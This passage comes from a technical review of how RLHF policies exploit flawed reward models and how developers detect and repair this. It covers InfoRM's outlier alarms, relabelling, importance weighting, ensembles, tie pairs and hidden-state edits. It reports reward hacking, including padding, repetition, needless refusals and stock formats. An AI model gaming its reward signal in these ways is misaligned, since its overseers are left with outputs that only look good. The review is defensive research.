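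where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. Here KL measures how far the values' distributions are from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1. For each value it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every response, the value is pure noise and the penalty is 0. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.82, or 0.08 after multiplying by a β of 0.1. The network will therefore store information in that value only if this reduces its prediction loss by more than the weighted penalty.

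InfoRM's training objective removes details that don't help predict the labels, but it doesn't necessarily remove misleading cues. If people usually chose the longer answer in the training data, length does help predict their choices, and the objective gives no direct reason to discard it. Still, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model. The objective's penalty on stored information may have kept InfoRM from representing length in detail.

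Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a gold reward model built on Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, trained ordinary reward models and InfoRM on these labels, and optimised the policy against each. With an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising, and the problem was worse when they flipped 25% of the labels. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

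They also repeated the policy training on prompts from Flan, a collection the reward models had not trained on. The final gold score dropped sharply with the ordinary reward model but stayed fairly stable with InfoRM. This is direct evidence about reusing a reward model on new prompts. It doesn't cover reuse with a new starting model, because the policy was the same as before and had written the responses the reward models trained on.

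### Watching for outliers

Miao and colleagues looked for warning signs by comparing the compressed representations of responses from before and after reinforcement learning. They asked GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward model, based on features such as repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. The representations of most of these responses lay far from those of the starting policy's responses.

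Their first alarm was the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the trained policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response of the starting policy, and adds up the distances, weighted by the number of responses nᵢ in each cluster:

CSI = n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + ….

If 90 responses are in a cluster at distance 0.1 and 10 are in a cluster at distance 8, the index is 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 8 = 89, so a small group of strange responses can dominate it. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, but it remained much lower in the run with InfoRM.

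This index has no natural threshold, because it grows with the number of responses and depends on the scale of the representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with a statistical test. They calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the starting policy's representations, and then measure how unusual a new representation s is by its Mahalanobis distance:

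D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

The distance accounts for how much the starting policy's responses vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, with no correlation between the two. A response 2 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 1, but one 2 units from the mean in the second has a distance of 4.

If the starting representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance of at least D. In this two-dimensional example, the probability is e^(−D²/2), or 61% for a distance of 1 and 0.03% for a distance of 4. The test flags a response if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP, is the share of responses flagged. If the test flags 30 out of 200 responses, the MOP is 15%, compared with about 1%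 for the starting policy.

In practice, the 1% is approximate. Miao and colleagues remove unusual starting responses to make the distribution closer to normal, and they first transform the representations, which makes the exploiting responses stand out more. A developer should therefore measure the MOP on fresh responses from the starting policy and use that as the baseline.

The 2025 study covers four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 had marked as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers. When the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping such runs when the alarm went off produced much better policies than letting them continue, and better policies than penalizing drift from the starting model. The researchers tested this stopping rule with one of the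 language models, on two sets of prompts.

They also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training, as a penalty. The table compares policies trained with InfoRM, with and without this penalty, against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and the usual drift penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses to prompts about harmful topics. Ties account for the remaining percentages.

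| Language model | InfoRM wins | InfoRM loses | InfoRM with distance penalty wins | InfoRM with distance penalty loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 32.9% | 45.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% | 37.8% | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1% | 27.3% | 42.1% | 18.8% |

InfoRM alone lost slightly more often than it won with Llama 3 and clearly more often with Qwen2.5, so compression by itself did not reliably solve the problem. When the distance penalty was added, InfoRM won more often than it lost with all four models. On prompts that asked for helpful answers, InfoRM did better than the ordinary set-up even without the penalty.

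InfoRM can also monitor a policy that is training on a different reward model, which is how the researchers detected exploitation of ordinary reward models. But the outlier test doesn't work reliably in an ordinary reward model's own hidden state, where outliers were more scattered and included many harmless responses. A developer who wants to reuse an ordinary reward model would therefore have to train an InfoRM model on the same preference data to serve as the monitor.

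The alarm's measured performance also depends on what GPT-4 counted as exploitation. The criteria covered repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant content, all of which look very different from the starting policy's responses. Fluent, relevant responses that make false claims might not meet these criteria, so the study can't show whether the alarm would detect a policy that learned to produce them.

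Reusing a reward model with another model family complicates the choice of reference point. Under simplifying assumptions, the penalty is equivalent to scoring each response with the least favourable reward head that still fits the preference data. That argument assumes that the responses in the preference data came from the policy's own starting model, which is no longer true when the reward model is reused this way. Comparing the new policy's responses with its own starting responses would measure how far it has drifted, but would miss a lack of coverage that existed from the start. Comparing them with the reward model's training responses would measure coverage, but might flag many good responses that merely differ in style. It would make sense to log both distances.

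### Predictions about a new policy

Most of these methods describe a reward model before anyone trains a policy on it, and few studies have checked whether the descriptions predict the policy's behavior. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between reward models' MRMBench scores and the quality of policies trained on them with PPO, which could help developers choose between reward models. But a larger or better-trained reward model may both score higher on MRMBench and produce a better policy, so the correlation doesn't show that a weakness in one probed quality causes the policy to fail on that quality. Malik and colleagues also found that a benchmark can fail to predict PPO results when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages.

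Liu and colleagues tested SparseRM in repeated rounds of training. In each round, the policy generated pairs of responses, SparseRM discarded the pairs it ranked incorrectly, and the policy trained on the rest with DPO. The resulting policies usually matched or beat those trained with other reward models. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the selected features remain valid as the policy's responses change. But this was a mild test, because the policy started from the same language model that supplied SparseRM's hidden states, and SparseRM only filtered the data, so the policy wasn't directly optimized for high scores. The reported results also come from the best of five rounds.

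InfoRM's alarm has the most direct support, but it detects problems only during a run, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a policy will find a flaw in the reward model. Miao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their first alarm was somewhat delayed and required generating responses to a set of test prompts. A developer would need to save checkpoints often enough to return to one from before the problem began.

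Even a correct finding about the reward model's internals may not predict a failure. Michaud and colleagues' grid-world reward model had learned the wrong rule but still trained good policies.

Nadaf proposes an experiment that would test such a prediction directly. A developer would deliberately leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use a "distortion index" to predict which quality a policy is most likely to sacrifice, and then train a policy with PPO to see whether that quality declines. Nadaf lists this as future work, along with a test of whether removing an unwanted direction from the reward head changes the behaviour of a policy trained on it.

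## Repairs that change the data or the training

A failed reward model is often worth repairing, because the labels are usually the expensive part and most of them are still valid. The developer can add to those labels, weight them differently, train several reward models on them, or train a new one starting from a different language model. Each repair addresses only some causes of failure.

| Repair | What it addresses | Main cost |
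|---|---|---|
| New labels on the new policy's outputs | Missing coverage, or a stronger policy that finds new errors | Labelling, and another training run per round |
| Keeping early and poor behaviour in the data | Missing coverage at the start of a run | Longer reward-model training |
| Weighting old pairs towards the new policy's outputs | A reward model too simple to fit old and new outputs equally well | Retraining, and access to the old policy |
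| Ensembles | Errors that differ between reward models | Several models to train and run |
| Hidden-state regularisation | Too narrow a fit to the preference data | An extra loss to tune |
| Pairs that differ only in an irrelevant feature | Misleading cues | Writing and checking the pairs |
| Choosing by policy coverage | Several reward models of unknown quality | A trained policy for each candidate |
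| Matching new objects to familiar ones | Several rewards that fit the same data | Text descriptions and language-model calls |
| Retraining on the policy's own lineage | A mismatch between reward model and policy | A new reward model for each lineage |

### New labels on the new policy's outputs

The most direct repair is to have people judge what the new policy does. In the three-state example, the reward model gave the unseen bad state C a score of 3. Fifty comparisons between C and the good state A would probably be enough to correct this score. People would choose A about 44 times, and the score gap that best fits those choices is ln(44/6), or about 2.0. With A's score fixed at 1, C's score would fall from 3 to about −1, its true reward.

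The next policy may find a different error, so developers usually repeat the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely run the pipeline only once and that developers keep updating the preference data and reward models.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of this loop. In each round, the current policy answers a new prompt twice, a labeller picks the better answer, and the pair is added to all the earlier ones. The reward model then trains on the whole collection, and the policy trains on the reward model. The reward model's loss also has a term subtracted from it, a multiple of the value that the best policy could reach under that reward. This term favours optimistic guesses about unlabelled responses, so the policy tries them and the next labels show whether they were good. If no more labels are coming,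 this optimism makes the failure in the three-state example more likely.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares several ways to run the loop. Each run had four rounds and used a policy of 410 million parameters and, in most cases, reward models of 70 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Policies trained on the first round's reward model fell to negative gold scores once their KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When the policy restarted from its original checkpoint in every round, policies from the fourth round still had positive gold scores at that distance.

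When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept improving. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies worked better, but the runs that had overoptimised most still didn't recover. So a developer who has repaired a reward model should normally train a fresh policy on it instead of continuing with the one that exposed the error.

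The labels also have to contain new information. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tested an existing method that generates labels from the new policy's own outputs. The method samples ten answers to a prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four answers, the method labels one of them as better than an answer from another group. In three of four comparisons, policies trained this way did worse than policies trained with ordinary PPO, which suggests that an answer a policy gives often is not always a good one.

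Other recent methods update the reward model continuously. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the current policy generates a group of responses at each step, and the reward model trains on them before scoring them for the policy's own update. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds the policy's last hidden states as an input to the reward model. This may help the reward model follow one policy closely, but it makes reuse harder because a policy from another family has different hidden states, which the reward model was not trained on.

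### Keeping early and poor behaviour in the data

New labels come from the latest policy, so a dataset made only of them leaves out the earlier behaviour that a relearner has to pass through. McKinney and colleagues suspected that this was why skilled samplers in HalfCheetah produced reward models that couldn't train a new policy from scratch. If they were right, the developer should save clips from every stage of training, including random movement, and keep them in every later version of the data.

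The iterated study compared three datasets for training the reward model: the latest round's pairs, all pairs from every round, and a mixture of rounds no larger than a single round. Using all pairs clearly gave the best policies, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The fixed-size mixture was only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from having more pairs, and only a little from their variety.

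Early data may matter more in control tasks, where a new policy starts with random movements. But including a small share of poor behaviour in the data may not be enough. In McKinney and colleagues' "stay inside" grid, single reward networks sometimes failed even though a tenth of the comparisons came from random behaviour.

Keeping the data from every round adds little to labeling costs because the developer has already paid for the labels, but the time needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

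### Weighting old labels for a new policy

A developer who can't afford new labels can change how much weight each existing label gets in training. Ackermann and colleagues argue for this by starting from a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve.

Suppose a reward model's score can only be a linear function of answer length. True quality rises up to 100 words and falls after that. The old policy wrote 95% of its answers below 100 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upward. A million more pairs from the old policy would only determine that slope more precisely. Training then moves the policy to answers of 100 to 200 words, and the reward model keeps pushing it toward longer answers even though they are now worse. A downward-sloping line would fit these answers better, but it would fit the old data worse.

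A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters represents people's preferences exactly. Without this problem, enough old data would eventually give the model the right scores for any response the old policy could produce. A misspecified model can only be more accurate on some responses by being less accurate on others, and the training data determine which. Ackermann and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, the model that best fits the old policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits the new policy's. The policy's updates are then wrong as well, so even unlimited training may not lead to the best policy.

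Their remedy, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, uses importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. The reward model minimises

average over the old pairs of w × (−ln P),

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice and

w = [π_new(preferred) / π_old(preferred)] × [π_new(rejected) / π_old(rejected)].

Suppose the old policy wrote the preferred response with probability 0.02 and the new one would write it with probability 0.06, a ratio of 3. For the rejected response, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. The pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it counts 50% more than before. The label doesn't affect the weight, because people would make the same choice whichever policy had written the two responses. In the length example, pairs of answers above 100 words would gain enough weight to make the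 line slope downward.

### The variance of the weights

Real responses have many tokens, and the tokens' ratios multiply. If the new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is 1.05^100, or about 130. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000, so it can outweigh thousands of other pairs. The reward model then depends on which few of these high-weight pairs happened to be in the dataset.

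Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest weight, W, and its sampling term shrinks as the square root of the number of pairs grows. If W is ten times larger, the developer needs a hundred times as many pairs to keep that term the same.

In their language-model experiments, they therefore limited the largest ratios and then flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. The flattening alone turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still gets a weight of 0.99. With weights this close to 1, the corrected loss may be very close to the ordinary one, so it is important to check what else changed in the experiments.

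### Results on summarisation and chat

The experimenters used the starting policy to write about 278,000 pairs of responses and a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold standard to label them. They trained a reward model, then alternated between training the policy on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model with new weights. At each switch, they also reset the critic and moved the reference point of the drift penalty to the current policy.

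The table shows how often the gold reward model scored a policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response. The standard method is PPO, except for Pythia 6.9B, where it is GRPO.

| Task | Policy | DPO | Standard method | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
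| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large and consistent, but those on chat are about three points and come from single runs. The chat gains could be chance, since the standard deviation was about two to three points in the one setting with three seeds, Pythia 1B on summaries. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge in place of the gold reward model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Training took a little longer, at 653 minutes instead of 549.

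An ablation suggests that much of the improvement doesn't come from the weights. In a single run on summaries, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the reference point of the drift penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so about two thirds of the three-stage gain was available without retraining the reward model. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they can't separate the effect of weighting from that of retraining. Changing the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend.

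A toy task gives better evidence for the argument itself. The policy chooses a point on a plane, the reward model is a very small network, and the experimenters didn't flatten the weights. PPO with the original reward model improved at first and then got worse, while three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the best possible reward.

### Where weighting has nothing to work with

Reweighting can't supply labels that don't exist. In the three-state example, no comparison involves C, so no choice of weights would lower its score.

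Language models meet the formal requirement for importance weighting because they give every possible response a nonzero probability. But a response with a probability of one in a billion would be expected to appear about 0.0006 times in 278,000 pairs. Importance weighting's guarantee, which holds with unlimited data, doesn't help a developer whose dataset contains no such response.

Developers can check this before retraining by calculating the effective sample size,

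(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

Suppose that 10 pairs out of 10,000 resemble the new policy's outputs and have a weight of 900 each, while the other 9,990 have a weight of 0.1 each. The effective sample size is about 12, so the developer would do better to buy new labels. Flattening the weights would raise this number, but only by giving more influence to pairs that the new policy is unlikely to write.

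The method also needs the old policy's probabilities for every response. A developer who kept the sampler can compute them, but public collections with responses from many different models may not include them. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation. They corrected for a policy's drift within one run and didn't test a relearner from another model family, whose outputs might overlap far less with the old data.

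### Ensembles and the third state

An ensemble is several reward models trained on the same data. Their scores agree where labels constrain them but can vary elsewhere. Suppose five reward models all give A a score of 1, but the original model gives the unseen state C a 3 and the other four give it −2, 0, 1 and −1. C's mean score is 0.2, so a relearner that uses the mean prefers A, without anyone having to label C.

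The mean offers limited protection because one extreme score can dominate it. If the 3 were a 13, C's mean would be 2.2 and the relearner would go to C. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the mean with two more cautious rules: the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows all three for C, with half the variance subtracted in the last row. The final column shows what happens if all five reward models make the same mistake.

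| Rule | Scores 3, −2, 0, 1, −1 | Scores 3, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 2.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.28 | 2.99 |

Every rule ranks C below A in the middle column and above A in the last one. The cautious rules would keep the policy away from C even if C were really the best state, because disagreement between the reward models shows that their estimates are uncertain but not which estimate is right.

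Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They labelled the data with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and, in some runs, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 responses per prompt, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small drift penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

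These results were encouraging, but the setting was easy because averaging removes random label errors better than other kinds. Averaging five networks also helped in McKinney and colleagues' "stay inside" grid, where every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler.

### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to examine where ensembles of reward models fail. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy into five reward models with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

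The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. For the smallest size on summaries, accuracy averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained using one of them as its reward.

Reward models that shared a pretraining run gave more similar scores, even to responses that reward models from other pretraining runs scored much lower. An ensemble built from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than one that varied only the fine-tuning seed, like the ensemble Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds of ensemble worked better than a single reward model.

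Neither kind of ensemble eliminated exploitation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. The ensemble members had all learned to favour these features because they were trained on the same preference data. An ensemble can correct one member's error only if another member doesn't make it. Ensembles therefore work much better against gaps in the data's coverage than against misleading cues in the data.

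Combining scores also requires the reward models to share a zero point, which preference pairs don't fix. One model might score all the answers to a prompt around 5 and another around −5, so the lowest score would always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)², the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Scores of 2 and 1 give a squared sum of 9, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 express the same preference and give 0.

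### What recent work adds on ensembles

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) formalises this pattern for reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As the number of models *n* grows, a policy optimised for their average reward approaches the policy optimised for the reward the process produces on average, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That is the policy people wanted if the reward models' errors average out to zero, but if the training process is biased, a larger ensemble converges more reliably on the biased policy. The result assumes perfect optimisation, and the researchers didn't test ensembles experimentally.

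Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the ensemble members' scores alone. Suppose five members all give a response about 3. Its quality may be 3, or it may be −1 with every score too high by 4. The scores and the disagreement among them are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer.

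They also calculate how many independent members an ensemble is worth. For J members whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation ρ, the number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In Afrin and Shihab's audit with real reward models, four ensemble members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the members' errors, and at that correlation even a thousand members would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true number of equivalent members may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and they show that noise in such a reference looks just like an error that all the members share.

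They then compared six ways to combine five reward models on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers for each. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, ranking answers by their lowest score did so for 13, and using the best single reward model did so for 9. None of the more elaborate rules reliably beat the mean. This doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues, who saw the mean fail under far stronger selection. The generator was also weak, so there were few correct answers to find.

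An ensemble normally multiplies the compute needed for scoring by its number of members. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists designs that need less compute because their members share one pretrained model and differ only in small parts, such as the reward head or a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights). *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three reward heads on one shared model reduced overoptimisation compared with a single head. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were harder to exploit than ensembles of heads. But because the members of all these ensembles share a pretrained model, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they will also share many errors.

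Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study of language reward models in which choosing examples to label by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Developers should therefore include a random sample of the new policy's outputs when they buy labels, which also gives them a chance of catching errors that the whole ensemble shares.

### Regularising the hidden states

Other repairs try to make a single reward model generalise better. A pretrained language model's hidden states represent much about a text. Training on a comparatively small set of preference pairs can distort these representations, because any change that helps separate preferred from rejected texts in those particular pairs lowers the loss.

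*UMM-RM* describes a method that counters this by regularising the hidden states with an auxiliary text-generation loss. The reward model keeps learning to produce text while it learns to rank responses:

total loss = preference loss + α × text-generation loss,

where α sets how strongly the second task counts. Suppose that a change to the hidden states lowers the preference loss by 0.02 but raises the text loss by 0.5. With α at 0.1, the total rises by 0.03, so training rejects the change. The extra computation is modest, because both losses use the same hidden states.

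*UMM-RM* says the method improves generalisation to unfamiliar data but that single reward models can still inherit systematic biases. As with InfoRM, if labellers usually chose longer answers, the objective does not directly train the reward model to ignore length. The method is therefore better suited to reward models that fail on new wording or new subjects than to those that have learned a misleading cue.

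### Pairs that differ only in an irrelevant feature

Misleading cues call for data that contradict them. Once tests on altered inputs have identified a cue, the developer can write pairs in which only that cue differs and label them as ties. If the reward model scores a padded answer 2 points above a concise one with the same content, it predicts an 88% preference for the padding. Treating the tie as half a vote for each answer gives a loss of

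−½ ln(0.88) − ½ ln(0.12) = 1.13.

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers get equal scores, so training brings their scores together. Labeling takes almost no work because the developer knows in advance that the answers are equally good.

The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty, which improved best-of-64 choices but lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs. Adding ties is likely to involve the same trade-off. If people do prefer somewhat longer answers, too many ties will train the reward model to ignore that preference.

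If the rewriter adds facts while lengthening an answer, labeling the two versions a tie teaches the reward model that added facts don't improve an answer. The repair also covers only the cues that someone has thought of, so a policy may learn to exploit another.

### Choosing among existing reward models

A developer may have several old reward models and not know which suits the new policy. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest judging each reward model by how well the policy it produces covers the best policy. The coverage coefficient is the average of π*(response)/π(response) over responses drawn from π*, where π* is the best policy and π is the candidate. A value of 1 is perfect, and larger values are worse.

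Suppose the best policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A candidate with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a coefficient of 1.36. A second candidate with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 has a coefficient of 13, because it rarely gives the best policy's most likely answer. The error bound for learning from a policy's labelled outputs is proportional to this coefficient divided by the square root of the number of labelled pairs. The second candidate would therefore need about 90 times as many labelled pairs as the first to reach the same bound.

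The coefficient can't be measured directly because nobody knows the best policy in advance. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the drift penalty, a policy whose true value is close to the best must also cover the best policy well, so the developer can look for high value instead. The guarantee is loose because it contains a factor of roughly e^(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is nearly 500 million. The theorem supports the direction of the advice but gives little indication of how close to the best a policy's value must be.

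One repair is to train a policy with each candidate reward model, compare each policy with the one currently in training, and select by win rate. The selected policy helps generate responses, but human labels on those responses still determine what the final policy learns. An imperfect reward model can therefore speed up learning without determining the result. Researchers tested this approach by fine-tuning T5 models on summaries. Its main drawback is the need to train a separate policy for every candidate reward model.

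Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a training run. The developer samples responses from the untrained policy and scores them with both the candidate and a gold reward model. The developer then averages the gold scores, weighting each response by e^(candidate score/λ), where λ is the strength of the drift penalty. The result is the average gold score that perfect training would reach. For example, suppose three equally likely responses have gold scores of 0, 1 and 0, and λ is 1. Training on a candidate that scores them 0, 2 and 1 would raise the average gold score from 0.33 to 0.67, while training on one that scores them 0, 1 and 2 would lower it to 0.24.

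They suggest this use without testing it. Because all the samples come from the untrained policy, the test could still favour a reward model that does badly in PPO, as Malik and colleagues' Llama-based ones did. The test takes little compute and can rule out bad candidates, but those that pass still need a short pilot run.

### Matching new objects to a robot's training data

For robots, the ambiguity often concerns objects. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee around a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, although the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. Both rewards fit the demonstrations, and more demonstrations with the same cup and laptop wouldn't distinguish between them.

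GIFT leaves the learned reward unchanged and alters its input. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the person's demonstrations with movements from a simple controller and describes the intent that distinguishes them, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o classifies whether it plays the same role under that intent as an object from training. If so, the reward function scores it as if it were the familiar object. For example, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush, but a toothbrush counts as irrelevant, despite its similarity to a paintbrush in shape and name.

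The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects. For 250 pairs of movements per scene, they measured how often the adjusted reward ranked the movement the person would prefer higher. GIFT beat the best alternative by about 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by prompting the language model without the intent. GIFT also favoured the correct unfamiliar objects in two tasks with a physical robot arm.

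The repair needs no new labels or retraining, but it introduces a new possible source of error, because the language model may infer an intent that is too narrow or too broad. GIFT cannot abstain when the inference is uncertain. Letting the user state or confirm the intent could help prevent these errors. The experiments also gave the system clean text descriptions of every object, which a camera-based robot would have to produce itself. They tested only choices between sampled movements, so they don't show whether a policy trained at length on the adjusted reward would exploit errors in the matching.

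### Retraining on the policy's own lineage

When the new policy comes from another model family, Malik and colleagues advise using the existing preference data to train a new reward model from the policy's own lineage. Their evidence comes from a single policy, Tulu.

A training recipe's good record with one family of language models doesn't automatically carry over to another, so the new reward model needs its own retraining test. Eisenstein and colleagues built reward models on language models with the same architecture and the same source of pretraining text, and most of the time those reward models still gave their highest scores to different responses. Changing the model family is a much larger change than changing the seed.

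Retraining also doesn't fix errors in the data. If the labels favour padding, even a reward model from the right lineage will learn to favour it. A sensible order is to correct the data first, by adding labelled outputs from the new policy and ties for known cues, and then train the new reward model on the corrected data. The extra training need not take long. In Ackermann and colleagues' smallest language-model runs, retraining the reward model took 42 minutes, while training the policy took more than eight hours.

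## Repairs that edit a trained reward model

A developer who knows which cue misleads a reward model may be able to fix the model without retraining it. The developer can find the cue in the hidden state and remove it just before the reward head calculates the score. This takes a few hundred matched examples and no new preference labels, and it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It works only if the cue has a separate direction in the hidden state, which is true of only some common biases.

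### Finding a direction and removing it

The method starts with pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, such as a long and a short version of the same answer. The developer runs both versions through the reward model and saves the last hidden states. Subtracting the average for the short versions from the average for the long ones largely cancels what the versions share and gives a vector called the difference of means. Dividing this vector by its length gives a direction, p, of length 1.

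Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are (4, 6) for long answers and (1, 2) for short ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). To remove the feature from a hidden state h, the developer subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely, a method researchers call null-space projection. The table shows the effect on two answers when the reward head's weights, w, are (1.4, 0.2).

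| Answer | Hidden state | Score | Hidden state after the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (2, 1) | 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| Long and wrong | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The wrong answer originally scores 2 points higher than the correct one. The length direction contributes 5 points to the wrong answer and 2 to the correct answer, so removing it puts the correct answer ahead by 1 point.

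Because the reward head is linear, the developer can get the same result by editing its weights once. The new weights are w − α(p · w)p, or (0.8, −0.6) in this example. The edited model takes no more compute to run, and restoring the old weights undoes the edit. To remove several directions, the developer first makes them perpendicular, so the edit doesn't subtract any shared part twice.

If accurate answers also tend to lie along p, the edit removes credit for accuracy as well as length. In the extreme case where w itself points along p, every response would get the same score.

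### Length bias in both directions

Fein and colleagues tested this edit on five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length bias used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because a correct solution can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each test problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a version of the correct one padded to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

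| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | After | Padded correct solution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

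The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions came from a preference for length, so the edit succeeded even though it lowered that accuracy to 46.6%.

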